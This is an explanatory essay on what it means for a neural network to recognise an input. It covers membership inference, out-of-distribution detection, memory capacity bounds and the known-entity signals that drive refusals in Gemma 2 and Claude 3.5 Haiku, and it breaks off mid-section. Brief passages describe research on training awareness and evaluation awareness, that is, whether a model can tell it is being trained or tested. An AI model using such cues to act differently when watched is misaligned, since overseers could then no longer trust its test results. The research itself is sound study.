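# Whether a neural network can tell that it recognises an input, and what that tells it

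## Five things that recognising an input can mean

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to fit examples. After training, the network often responds differently to material it learned from than to other material. For example, a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, will complete a famous line of Shakespeare word for word, but will often make something up when the line comes from an obscure play. People tend to say that the network recognises the famous line.

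How we describe recognition matters in practice, because a signal that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Authors want to know whether a company trained a model on their books. A hospital wants a warning when a scan looks like nothing in the training set. Anyone who asks a chatbot about a little-known person would rather hear "I don't know" than a made-up biography. "Recognition" can refer to at least five separate questions, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

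### What a network computes, and when

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Suppose a toy network has two weights and receives the input 2. It multiplies the input by the first weight, 3, to get 6, then multiplies the 6 by the second weight, 2, and outputs 12. The 6 is an activation, a number that the network computes on the way to its output. The whole computation from 2 to 12, with both weights fixed, is a forward pass.

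Suppose the right answer was 10. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the squared error, (12 − 10)² = 4. The backward pass then works from the output towards the input and calculates how fast the loss would grow if each weight grew, which is 16 for the first weight and 24 for the second. An update moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With steps of one hundredth of those rates, the weights become 2.84 and 1.76, and the next forward pass on the same input gives 9.997. Training repeats this cycle over an enormous number of examples. The finished network usually runs only the forward pass.

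A language model does the same thing on a larger scale. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the process. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its several dozen layers computes an internal state, which is a long list of activations, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position.

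The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The log-likelihood of a text is the same quantity without the minus sign, usually averaged over the tokens.

A forward pass computes f(x; θ, m), where x is the input, θ is the full set of weights and m is the running mode. The standard example is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and scales up the rest. Engineers switch it off for deployment. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, point out that many recent language models omit dropout, in which case m may be identical in training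 and in use. If there is random noise, m includes the particular random draw, so that x, θ and m together determine the output.

A network can base a judgement only on x, θ and m. The training data is not among these, so it can affect a judgement only through the weights it left behind. For example, if a network has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the numbers in the data, then training on 4 and 6 leaves a weight of 5, and so does training on 5 and 5. The network cannot then work out which of the two datasets it was trained on. A real model has billions of weights and keeps far more information about its data, but it still cannot distinguish between datasets that would have left it with the same weights. The only exception is when x itself contains facts about the training data, for instance because a user pasted in a list of the documents. A model that answers from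 such a list is reading, so its answer is no evidence that it recognises anything.

### Reading a signal from outside

A recognition signal is any quantity in the activations or outputs that differs between inputs the network has learned about and inputs it has not. Log-likelihood is one candidate. Researchers often look for others inside the network with linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced.

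In the general method described by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict a property of the input from those activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the example in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the probe must separate true statements from false ones using the activations they cause. If a layer had just two activations and the probe classified a statement as true when the first minus the second was above zero, then (5, 2) would count as true and (1, 4) as false.

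True-positive rate, false-positive rate and AUROC measure how well a signal separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 correctly flags two of the three familiar inputs, a true-positive rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the two unfamiliar ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. Another threshold would give other rates. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones.

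### The five questions

*Membership* means that a particular item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes inferring membership as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then presents either an item from that dataset or a fresh one, and the player must say which it is.

With text, it is hard to decide what counts as the same item. If a model trained on a page, a copy with one comma moved is strictly a different page, yet the model has trained on practically everything in it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a sequence as a member if the data contains a sequence of the same length within some small chosen distance of it. Other definitions use shared runs of text, and *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) mentions thresholds of 50 characters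 and of 8 tokens. That paper also distinguishes the definition of membership, which determines whether an item is a member, from a test for membership, which tries to detect whether it is. The definition doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so an item can be a member even if the model retains nothing of it.

*Resemblance* means that an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An input that doesn't is called out-of-distribution (OOD). It can differ in style, such as a cartoon of a cat given to a network trained on photographs of cats, or it can belong to a category for which the network has no label.

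Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish this question from two that are often substituted for it, whether the input produces unusual activations and whether the network is unsure which label to give. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs can label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Resemblance also comes in degrees. If a model was trained on Portuguese novels and English contracts, a Portuguese rental contract resembles its training data in both language and subject, even though that data contains no Portuguese contracts.

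*Knowledge* means that the network can correctly answer a given question about the input x. A model may be able to name a novel's author but not its publisher. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the weights. Correctness is also separate from confidence, since a network can be wrong at 95% confidence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

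*Recency* is how lately the network learned something. The obvious measure is the number of updates since training last included it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, distinguish this from the time since first exposure, and the two can differ greatly for anything that training repeats. Both are measured within the training run, so a sermon from 1600 may be the most recent thing a model learned.

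*Training status* is whether the current forward pass is part of training, which ordinarily means that a backward pass and an update will follow it. Fornasiere and colleagues call a model's ability to tell this training awareness. They distinguish cues in the prompt from cues that do not depend on the prompt, such as active dropout. In the notation above, prompt cues are in x and the others are in m. The backward pass cannot supply a cue to the forward pass that it follows.

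### Where the answers part

The table applies the five questions to five inputs to a language model. Membership, recency and the traces in the weights all refer to the updates made so far.

| Input | Membership | Resemblance | Knowledge | Recency | Training status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous sentence, repeated thousands of times in the data | Yes | Yes | Yes: its author, how it continues | Probably recent, since copies turn up throughout | Could be either |
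| A web page that training included once | Yes | Yes | Often no, for details found nowhere else | Anywhere from the first update to the last | Could be either |
| A new page on a common topic | No | Yes | Often yes, for facts that other pages share | None for the page; perhaps recent for the topic | Could be either |
| An invented athlete's name | No | Yes, as a name | No: there is no career to describe | None | Could be either |
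| Random characters | No, barring a coincidence | No | No for meaning; perhaps yes for "which character comes first?" | None | Could be either |

For the famous sentence, the answer is yes for membership, resemblance and knowledge, which is probably why people confuse them. Only recency can have a different answer. If the developers had filtered the sentence out of the last third of training, the model could still recite it long after the last exposure.

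Membership in the training data does not guarantee knowledge of a page's contents. Suppose a village museum's web page, which gives its opening hours, appears once in the training data. The data contains many similar pages, but one update may have changed the weights too little to store these hours, or later updates may have undone the effect. A model's failure to give the hours therefore does not show that the page was absent. Membership also does not indicate when in training the page appeared.

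A new page explaining photosynthesis reverses the pattern, showing knowledge without membership. The model never trained on the page but can answer questions about it, because thousands of other pages gave the same facts. Some of the page's wording may also have been in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) observes that unseen documents share many exact word sequences with training data, and *SoK* (2024) calls such partly seen texts "quasi-members". Recency also differs between the page and its topic, because the model never saw the page but might have trained on the topic a few updates ago.

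Joren Palvette is an invented midfielder whose name has ordinary syllables and the same shape as thousands of real names. Like the photosynthesis page, the name resembles the training data without being in it, but the network has learned about photosynthesis and has learned nothing about Palvette. So a network may or may not be able to answer questions about an input that resembles its training data but wasn't in it. This is why the internal signals that separate known names from unknown ones in language models are interesting in their own right.

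A string of random characters is recognised in almost none of these senses. A model may still be able to say which character comes first, because the input itself contains the answer, even if the model has never trained on that string or anything much like it. An input can also be in the training data without resembling typical training text. For example, a software licence key that people have copied onto thousands of web pages looks random, but it appears in the training data many times.

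The last column is the same in every row because nothing about these inputs determines whether the model is being trained on them. Familiarity is a poor guide in both directions. The famous sentence is highly familiar even when a user types it into a finished chatbot and no training is going on. When the photosynthesis page first appears in training, the weights hold no trace of that page, because they are updated only after the pass.

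### Present, used, reported

For each of the five questions, one can make three different claims about a network: that the answer is present in its activations, that the network uses that answer, and that the network can report it.

A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property of the input than the input does (the data-processing inequality). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, for linguistic properties and under a mild assumption, the activations contain just as much information as the original sentence. If so, a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover any such property from them, and knowing that the information is present would tell us almost nothing about the network.

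Membership has a similar problem. If the activations preserve which text went in, a decoder with a list of the training data could look the text up, and the decoder would then be doing the recognising. A narrower and more useful claim is that a simple probe, fitted to some labelled inputs, also separates training data from other inputs among examples it was not fitted to. Even a modest probe can memorise its own labels, so Belinkov describes a control that trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts the resulting score from the original one.

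*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful information from information in a usable format. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder can read that identity only after further processing. Conversely, a rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form even when the texture has no bearing on where the food is.

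A layer can also carry readable information that no later computation uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses a map of Toronto to explain what exploiting information requires. Someone who finds their way by the map is exploiting its information about the streets, while someone who can only mop up milk with it is not. A fairly direct test for networks, recommended by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, is to remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected. They caution that an effect on behaviour shows that the altered component matters but may still leave its function unclear.

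Reporting is more specific than use, because the network has to put the information into words when asked, and those words have to depend on the information. Laubrock distinguishes what a model represents from how it turns that representation into an answer, and either step can go wrong without the other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses "verbalizable" only for representations that a model is poised to speak about if the occasion arises, not for those that happen to reach the output in one particular context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, study a related question, whether a model can tell that a prompt comes from a test. They use a different method for each claim: a probe for what the activations contain, an intervention on the activations for their causal effect, and a second model to grade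 what the first one writes.

The name of an invented player, Joren Palvette, illustrates how these claims differ. If a probe can distinguish his name from the names of real players, the signal is present. If weakening the signal makes the model invent a career for him where it had previously declined to answer, the model was using the signal. Suppose someone asks the model whether the name is familiar, and it says no. The reply is true, but the model might say the same about any name that isn't famous. The reply counts as a report of the signal only if it changes when the signal does.

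## How much memory it takes to know that something has been seen

A network can recognise an item only if training left some trace of it in the weights, which can store a limited amount of information. Recognising an item takes a much smaller trace than reproducing it. Psychologists measured a similar difference in people long before anyone looked for it in language models.

### Ten thousand pictures

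Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, once each, for five seconds. The students then looked at 160 pairs of photographs, one from the series and one new, and wrote down which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 mistakes on average, and so were right 83% of the time. Someone who has forgotten a picture still guesses right half the time, so Standing doubled the mistakes to get the number of guesses, and estimated that the students had retained about 6,600 pictures.

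The students chose whichever picture looked more familiar, so the fraction they got right, 0.83, is also the AUROC of their sense of familiarity. It might have been higher with a less demanding schedule. Standing tried the five days of viewing himself and called the effects "extremely gruelling and unpleasant".

Recall was much worse than recognition. In another of his experiments, ten people saw 200 photographs and then had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They recalled about 52, after a correction for guessing, but recognised an estimated 175 on a test straight afterwards. With printed words the figures were about 25 and 135.

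A recognition test is easier partly because it supplies the picture. Memory only has to provide enough to tell that picture from the alternative, and how much that takes depends on the alternative. Standing mentions an earlier study in which people did badly with pictures deliberately made very easy to confuse.

*Computational models can distinguish the contribution from different mechanisms to familiarity recognition* (Read, Delhaye and Sougné, 2023) defines familiarity as knowing that you have come across something before, without recalling the context. For example, you may be sure you know a face on the train but have no idea from where. Recollection is consciously remembering the event. Researchers disagree about whether these are separate processes. According to Kazanovich and Borisyuk's *A computational model of familiarity detection for natural pictures*, some regard recollection as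 a more detailed version of familiarity, while others assign familiarity to the perirhinal cortex, a small area of the temporal lobe, and recollection to the hippocampus. Either way, the two tasks have different storage requirements, and a very simple artificial network is enough to work out how different they are.

### Familiarity in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, has N units that can each be +1 or −1, and a weight for every pair of units. A pattern is one setting of all the units. To store a pattern, the Hebb rule adds 1/N to the weight between any two units that have the same sign in it, and subtracts 1/N where the signs differ. After P patterns, the weight between units i and j is

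w_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j,

where the sum runs over the stored patterns, and ξ_i is the value of unit i in each one. The network keeps no separate copy of any pattern. For recall, it starts from a damaged pattern and updates the units one by one, setting each to the sign that the weighted sum of the others favours, until nothing changes.

Testing for familiarity requires no updating. It uses a quantity called the energy of a pattern s,

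E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The energy is low when the pattern's signs agree with the weights. Take four units and store (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weight between the first two units is +¼, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −¼. When the stored pattern comes back, each of the six pairs contributes −¼, for an energy of −1.5. The pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) agrees with the weights on only two pairs and has an energy of +0.5.

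*Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier, 2001) counts a pattern as familiar if its energy in a network of N units is below −N/4. With four units the threshold is −1, which classifies both patterns correctly. In a large network, stored patterns have an average energy of about −N/2 and new random patterns an average of about 0, so the threshold is halfway between them. A stored pattern still counts as familiar after small changes. If a tenth of its units flip, its energy rises to about −0.32N, which is below the threshold.

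The other stored patterns limit the capacity, because each one adds a random amount to the energy. With P random patterns in store, these amounts have a standard deviation of √(P/2). An error rate of 1% requires the threshold to be 2.33 standard deviations from each average:

N/4 = 2.33 √(P/2), which gives P ≈ 0.023 N².

Recall breaks down much earlier than familiarity, at about 0.145 N patterns, where N is the number of units. A network of 1,000 units can recall about 145 patterns and recognise about 23,000 as familiar. In simulations, Bogacz and colleagues found capacities close to the theoretical ones.

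The difference between N and N² comes from how much each task has to store per pattern. The network has about N²/2 distinct weights for storage. Recall has to restore all N units, so each pattern takes up storage proportional to N, and the number of patterns can grow only in proportion to N. A familiarity judgement has the same two possible answers however large the pattern is, and *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) puts the requirement at a single bit per pattern. Because that amount is fixed, the number of patterns can grow in proportion to the number of weights, and therefore to N².

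A network holding 23,000 patterns can't reproduce any of them, but its weights can still be used to tell them from new patterns with 99% reliability. A network's failure to reproduce something is therefore weak evidence that its weights hold no trace of it.

In this set-up, though, something outside the network calculates the energy and compares it with the threshold, so the network itself makes no use of the recognition signal. Bogacz and colleagues therefore designed a second network whose own units do an equivalent calculation. It has about half the capacity, 0.012 N² at the same error rate. They modelled it on the perirhinal cortex of monkeys, where about a quarter of the neurons respond strongly to a new object and only weakly or briefly when it appears again. They estimate that the human perirhinal cortex, if it works similarly, could distinguish about 100 million familiar patterns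 from new ones with one error in a million. A recall model of a hippocampal region with a similar number of neurons can recall about 100,000. These figures are calculated from neuron counts and an assumed mechanism, so I wouldn't rely on their exact values.

The formulas also assume that the patterns are random and unrelated. Bogacz and colleagues tested what happens when patterns overlap. They generated a 50-bit pattern and stored 15 others that each shared 10 bits with it, but not the pattern itself. In 62.4% of 1,000 runs, the network classed the unstored pattern as familiar, so resemblance produced a false report of membership. People make the same mistake. After hearing a list such as "sugar, sour, chocolate", they often claim to have heard "sweet".

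Overlap also affects capacity. *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz and Brown, 2003) compares the Hebb rule with an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens the connections from active inputs so that a repeated stimulus causes a smaller response. With correlated inputs, the anti-Hebbian networks could recognise up to thousands of times more stimuli than the Hebbian ones. Read and colleagues tried both rules on photographs, after a pretrained image network had converted them into lists of features. The anti-Hebbian version matched human results on Standing's task, but the Hebbian version failed once the set of pictures was large. Kazanovich and Borisyuk's anti-Hebbian model had a high capacity for natural photographs but a low one for abstract images and for photographs with scrambled pixels. The constant 0.023 therefore applies only to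 one learning rule and one kind of input.

### Novelty as prediction error

A network can also detect novelty without storing patterns in any explicit way. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted a program that learns video games by trial and error to seek out places it had not yet visited. Their method uses two extra networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens that the program encounters, and learns to output the same numbers as the target. The novelty score of a screen x is the squared distance between the two outputs,

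‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's numbers mean nothing in themselves. They give the predictor something to learn that it can only get right, in general, near the screens it has practised on.

The fixed random target solves a problem with an older approach, which rewards a program for failing to predict what happens next. Such a program can get stuck watching television static, because static stays unpredictable. The random target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can learn it. With novelty as its only reward, a program using this target consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which ordinary rewards are rare.

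Burda and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, which would make every input look familiar. For example, if the target were the straight line f(x) = 2x + 1 and the predictor could be any straight line, two examples would be enough to fix the predictor completely. Its error would then be zero even on inputs a million times larger than any it had trained on. To check for this, they trained the predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. Its error on the other digit fell as the number of training examples rose, so it hadn't simply copied the target everywhere.

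That result may not hold for longer training. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the novelty signal fades as the predictor adapts, and the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network. The scale of the inputs matters too, because if the target's outputs barely vary between inputs, the predictor can get them nearly right without having learned anything about a particular input. Burda and colleagues therefore normalise the screens first.

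The test images in the digit experiment were new, and their error fell because the predictor had trained on other images of the same digit. A low score therefore indicates that an input resembles the training data, which, of the five questions, is the one an explorer needs answered. A membership test has to reject a new image of a familiar digit, and that requires a minimum amount of memory.

### What a low false-positive rate costs

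Suppose a memory must say yes to every one of n stored items, and may wrongly say yes to a share ε of all other items. Consider one possible state of the memory. A random item gets a yes from it with probability ε, so a random set of n items gets n yeses with probability εⁿ. To have a suitable state for every set it might have to store, the memory needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ different states. Distinguishing that many states takes

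n log₂(1/ε) bits.

The answer to "have I seen this?" is one bit, but a memory needs more than one bit per item to answer reliably. When the pool of possible items is very large, the lower bound for set membership is log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the false-positive rate. That is about 6.6 bits at a rate of 1% and about 10 bits at 0.1%. With one bit per item, the figure in the simple argument for Hopfield networks, a memory would mistake at least half of all new items for ones it had seen.

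The formula doesn't include the item's length, so recognising a novel takes no more memory than recognising a sentence. Recall does depend on how much information the item contains. A random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and recalling it requires storing all of them. Recognising it with a 1% false-positive rate takes about a hundredth as much memory.

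The Hopfield network fits this accounting surprisingly well. With 1,000 units, it can recall 145 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 145,000 bits. It can recognise 23,000 patterns as familiar, at roughly 6.5 bits each (slightly less than 6.6, since the network may also miss 1% of them), or about 150,000 bits. The weights hold about the same amount of useful information in both cases, but recognition divides it among far more patterns.

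### How many bits a language model can hold

Applying the bound to a language model requires an estimate of how much its weights can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences like the one above. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. They measured how much each model memorised by taking the number of bits in the dataset and subtracting the number needed to encode it with the model's help. This amount grew with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

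The models in that experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with billions is an extrapolation. The figure is also a lower bound on capacity, because training may not make the best use of the weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other methods give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for a different family of models that memorised random labels.

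Morris and colleagues also compared recognition with recall on real text. In some cases, a test based on the model's loss identified training texts with an F1 score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, although the model could not complete any of them word for word. (F1 combines the share of training texts the test identifies with the share of its positive results that are correct.) As in the Hopfield network, traces too weak for recall were enough for recognition.

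### A worked example

Suppose a model with one billion parameters trains on four trillion tokens, divided into 4 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Recognising all of them with a 1% false-positive rate would take at least 6.64 bits per document, or about 27 billion bits in total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 billion bits, less than a seventh of that.

The model sizes here are hypothetical, but Morris and colleagues mention a real model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. With documents of the same length, it would need about 100 billion bits but could hold only about 29 billion. The table gives the lowest false-positive rate that the bound allows for each model, if the model misses no document and uses its entire capacity to recognise documents.

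| Capacity per parameter | 1 billion parameters, 4 billion documents | 8 billion parameters, 15 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits | 54% | 26% |
| 2 bits | 71% | 48% |
| 0.8 bits | 87% | 74% |

For the smaller model, the conclusion doesn't depend on these estimates. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the model's file is 16 billion bits, and no training method can fit 27 billion bits of information into it. The larger model's file would be 128 billion bits, so the conclusion for that model depends on the capacity estimate.

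Real training data contain repeated documents, which reduces the memory needed because a document that appears ten times needs only one trace. The smaller model could cover at most about 540 million distinct documents, so the average document would have to appear more than seven times for the model to cover its whole training set.

Structure in the training data can also reduce the memory needed. If the data include every article in an encyclopaedia, a model can accept anything that reads like one of those articles without storing a separate trace of each. This only works when the documents to be rejected are of a different kind. If training included an arbitrary half of the articles, the model would have to distinguish them from the other half, and the style they all share wouldn't help.

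The requirement that the model recognise every document it has seen is also strict. A model could instead use 6.6 bits for each of 540 million documents and treat the other 86% as new. The example is therefore compatible with a model that reliably recognises many documents, most plausibly those repeated often in training. It rules out a model of this size that recognises every document at a 1% false-positive rate when the documents are distinct and arbitrarily chosen.

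Actual models probably fall well short of the bound, since training rewards them for predicting text, not for recording which text they have seen. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more real text than it could memorise, it retained less about individual samples and learned more general patterns. How well anyone can detect single training documents in practice has to be measured.

The memory needed also depends heavily on the unit of recognition. If the same four trillion tokens came as books of 100,000 tokens, there would be only 40 million items to recognise. Recognising them with a 1% false positive rate would take about 270 million bits, or 7% of the smaller model's estimated capacity. The storage argument therefore rules out a complete register of web pages but not one of books.

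## Known-entity and unknown-entity signals in language models

A language model is more likely to recognise a person, a film or a city than a single web page, because the name recurs across many documents and each mention can add to the trace it leaves in the model. Several models contain signals that differ between names they can answer questions about and names they can't, and some of these signals affect whether the model answers. Establishing what the signals measure is harder, because models have learned many facts about most of the names that occur often in their training data, so a signal of frequency would usually look the same as a signal of knowledge.

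### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each of a model's internal states as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned stock:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the state, each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction in this state, and b is a constant. Training penalises the difference between the state and the sum, and also the number of nonzero strengths. A latent is one of these directions together with its strength.

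Suppose a state has two activations, (3, 4), and the stock contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions could produce the state together, with strengths of 3 and 4, but the third can produce it alone with a strength of 5, so the sparse description uses one latent. If that latent is active mostly on the names of cities, it may be the part of the state that represents cities.

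Researchers can also use the same directions to change a model's internal state. In steering, they add a multiple of a latent's direction to that state during the forward pass and observe the effect on the output.

### Names that Gemma 2 can and cannot answer questions about

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

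The labels therefore reflect what the model can answer, not how often a name occurred in its training data. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat noisy. A model can guess the genre of a song that was absent from its training data, or have learned a lot about a player but none of the facts on the list.

They then recorded the model's state at the last token of each name, when the model had read the whole name, and used ready-made sparse autoencoders to find which latents were active. Each latent's separation score for detecting unknown entities is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. A latent that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

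In the smaller Gemma 2 model (2 billion weights), the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find latents that worked for more than one kind of entity, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each latent by its worst score among players, films, songs and cities. They also excluded latents that were often active on random text. The latents that generalised best were also in the middle layers.

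The top "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active on a player called Wilson Brown, whose first and last names are both ordinary, so it doesn't simply mark rare spellings. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they expected, the unknown latents were active more often on these songs and the known latents less often.

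### What steering does to refusals

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which has only learned to predict text. The chat version has had further training (fine-tuning), including on examples of declining to answer when it lacks the information. To test whether the chat version uses the signal, Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it refused to answer.

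In the smaller model, steering with the unknown latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four kinds of entity, while steering with the known latent lowered them slightly. A third test altered every weight matrix that writes to the model's internal state so that it could no longer write along the unknown direction. If that direction were (1, 0), a contribution of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This change sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

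Since the directions came from the base model, fine-tuning probably linked refusals to a signal that already existed.

However, the steering added a vector about twice the norm, or length, of the state. In the toy example, the state (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and adding ten units of (1, 0) turns it into (13, 4), which is mostly the addition. Ordinary text might never produce a state like that. The near-100% refusal rate therefore shows that the direction can control refusals when it dominates the state, but not that it can do so at its usual strength.

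The effect of steering strength isn't smooth either. Ferrando and colleagues report how one chat model answered when asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, as they increased the steering coefficient. At zero, the answer was "Berlin, Germany". At 200, the response was that the model had no access to real-time information, and at 400, that it could find nothing about him. At 500, still within the range used for their tests, the response described him as a professional soccer player, and by 800 it gave his surname as Barnhart.

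The test that removed the unknown direction is better evidence that the model uses the signal, because it doesn't rely on oversized activations. But it removed the direction at every position and layer, so it can't show that the model was using the signal at the name in particular.

### How the signal affects the retrieval of facts

Each layer's attention mechanism has several heads that work in parallel. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name into the state at its last token. Later heads then copy attributes, such as the team a player belonged to, from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. To locate these heads, Ferrando and colleagues took activations from a prompt about a known entity, inserted them into the forward pass for an unknown one, and measured how far the output moved towards the known entity's answer.

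The heads that fetch attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering a known name with the unknown latent reduced this attention, and steering with the known latent increased it. The effect was clearest in the attribute-fetching heads but subtler in the larger Gemma 2 model.

The unknown latent could therefore cause refusals in two ways. Later layers might respond to the signal directly, or the signal might stop the facts about Michael Jordan from reaching the end of the prompt, so that the model can't use them in its answer. The refusal counts are consistent with both. In the second case, the latent would serve more to control retrieval than to signal that knowledge is missing.

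### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced parts of the model's computation with 30 million "features", similar to sparse autoencoder latents, and traced which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. They then checked the resulting diagrams by changing the features' strengths in the original model.

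One prompt was about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model didn't recognise his name. Without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". This is a sensible guess for a system trained to continue text, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. With the chat format, it produced an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features promotes an apology. The chat format itself activates this group through other features, so the group appears to be active by default for any question. A second group, for unfamiliar names, adds to the effect and seems to be active by default whenever a name appears. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the two default groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

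On this account, the model declines to answer unless something signals familiarity, so it does not need a separate way to detect ignorance. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened these features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

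The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the information to answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the features that were active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. These features partly suppressed the default refusal, and once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was the likely guess. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

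The model refused the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors. None of the known-answer features were active. Strengthening them made the model invent a paper for him, and strengthening them further increased the effect.

The Karpathy case goes wrong because the circuit responds to the name, while the question is about a particular fact. Recognising the name is decent evidence that the model can answer an easy question, such as what Karpathy works on, but weaker evidence that it can answer a more specific one.

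These results come from a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. Their interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal strengths, as in the Gemma 2 experiments. Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The same kind of intervention did make Gemma 2 refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, so either the two models differ or the features found in Haiku are only part of the mechanism.

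### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish models

To separate a model's familiarity with a name from the accuracy of its answers, researchers need to measure both across several kinds of names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names. The invented names follow Polish word patterns and are roughly as long as the famous ones.

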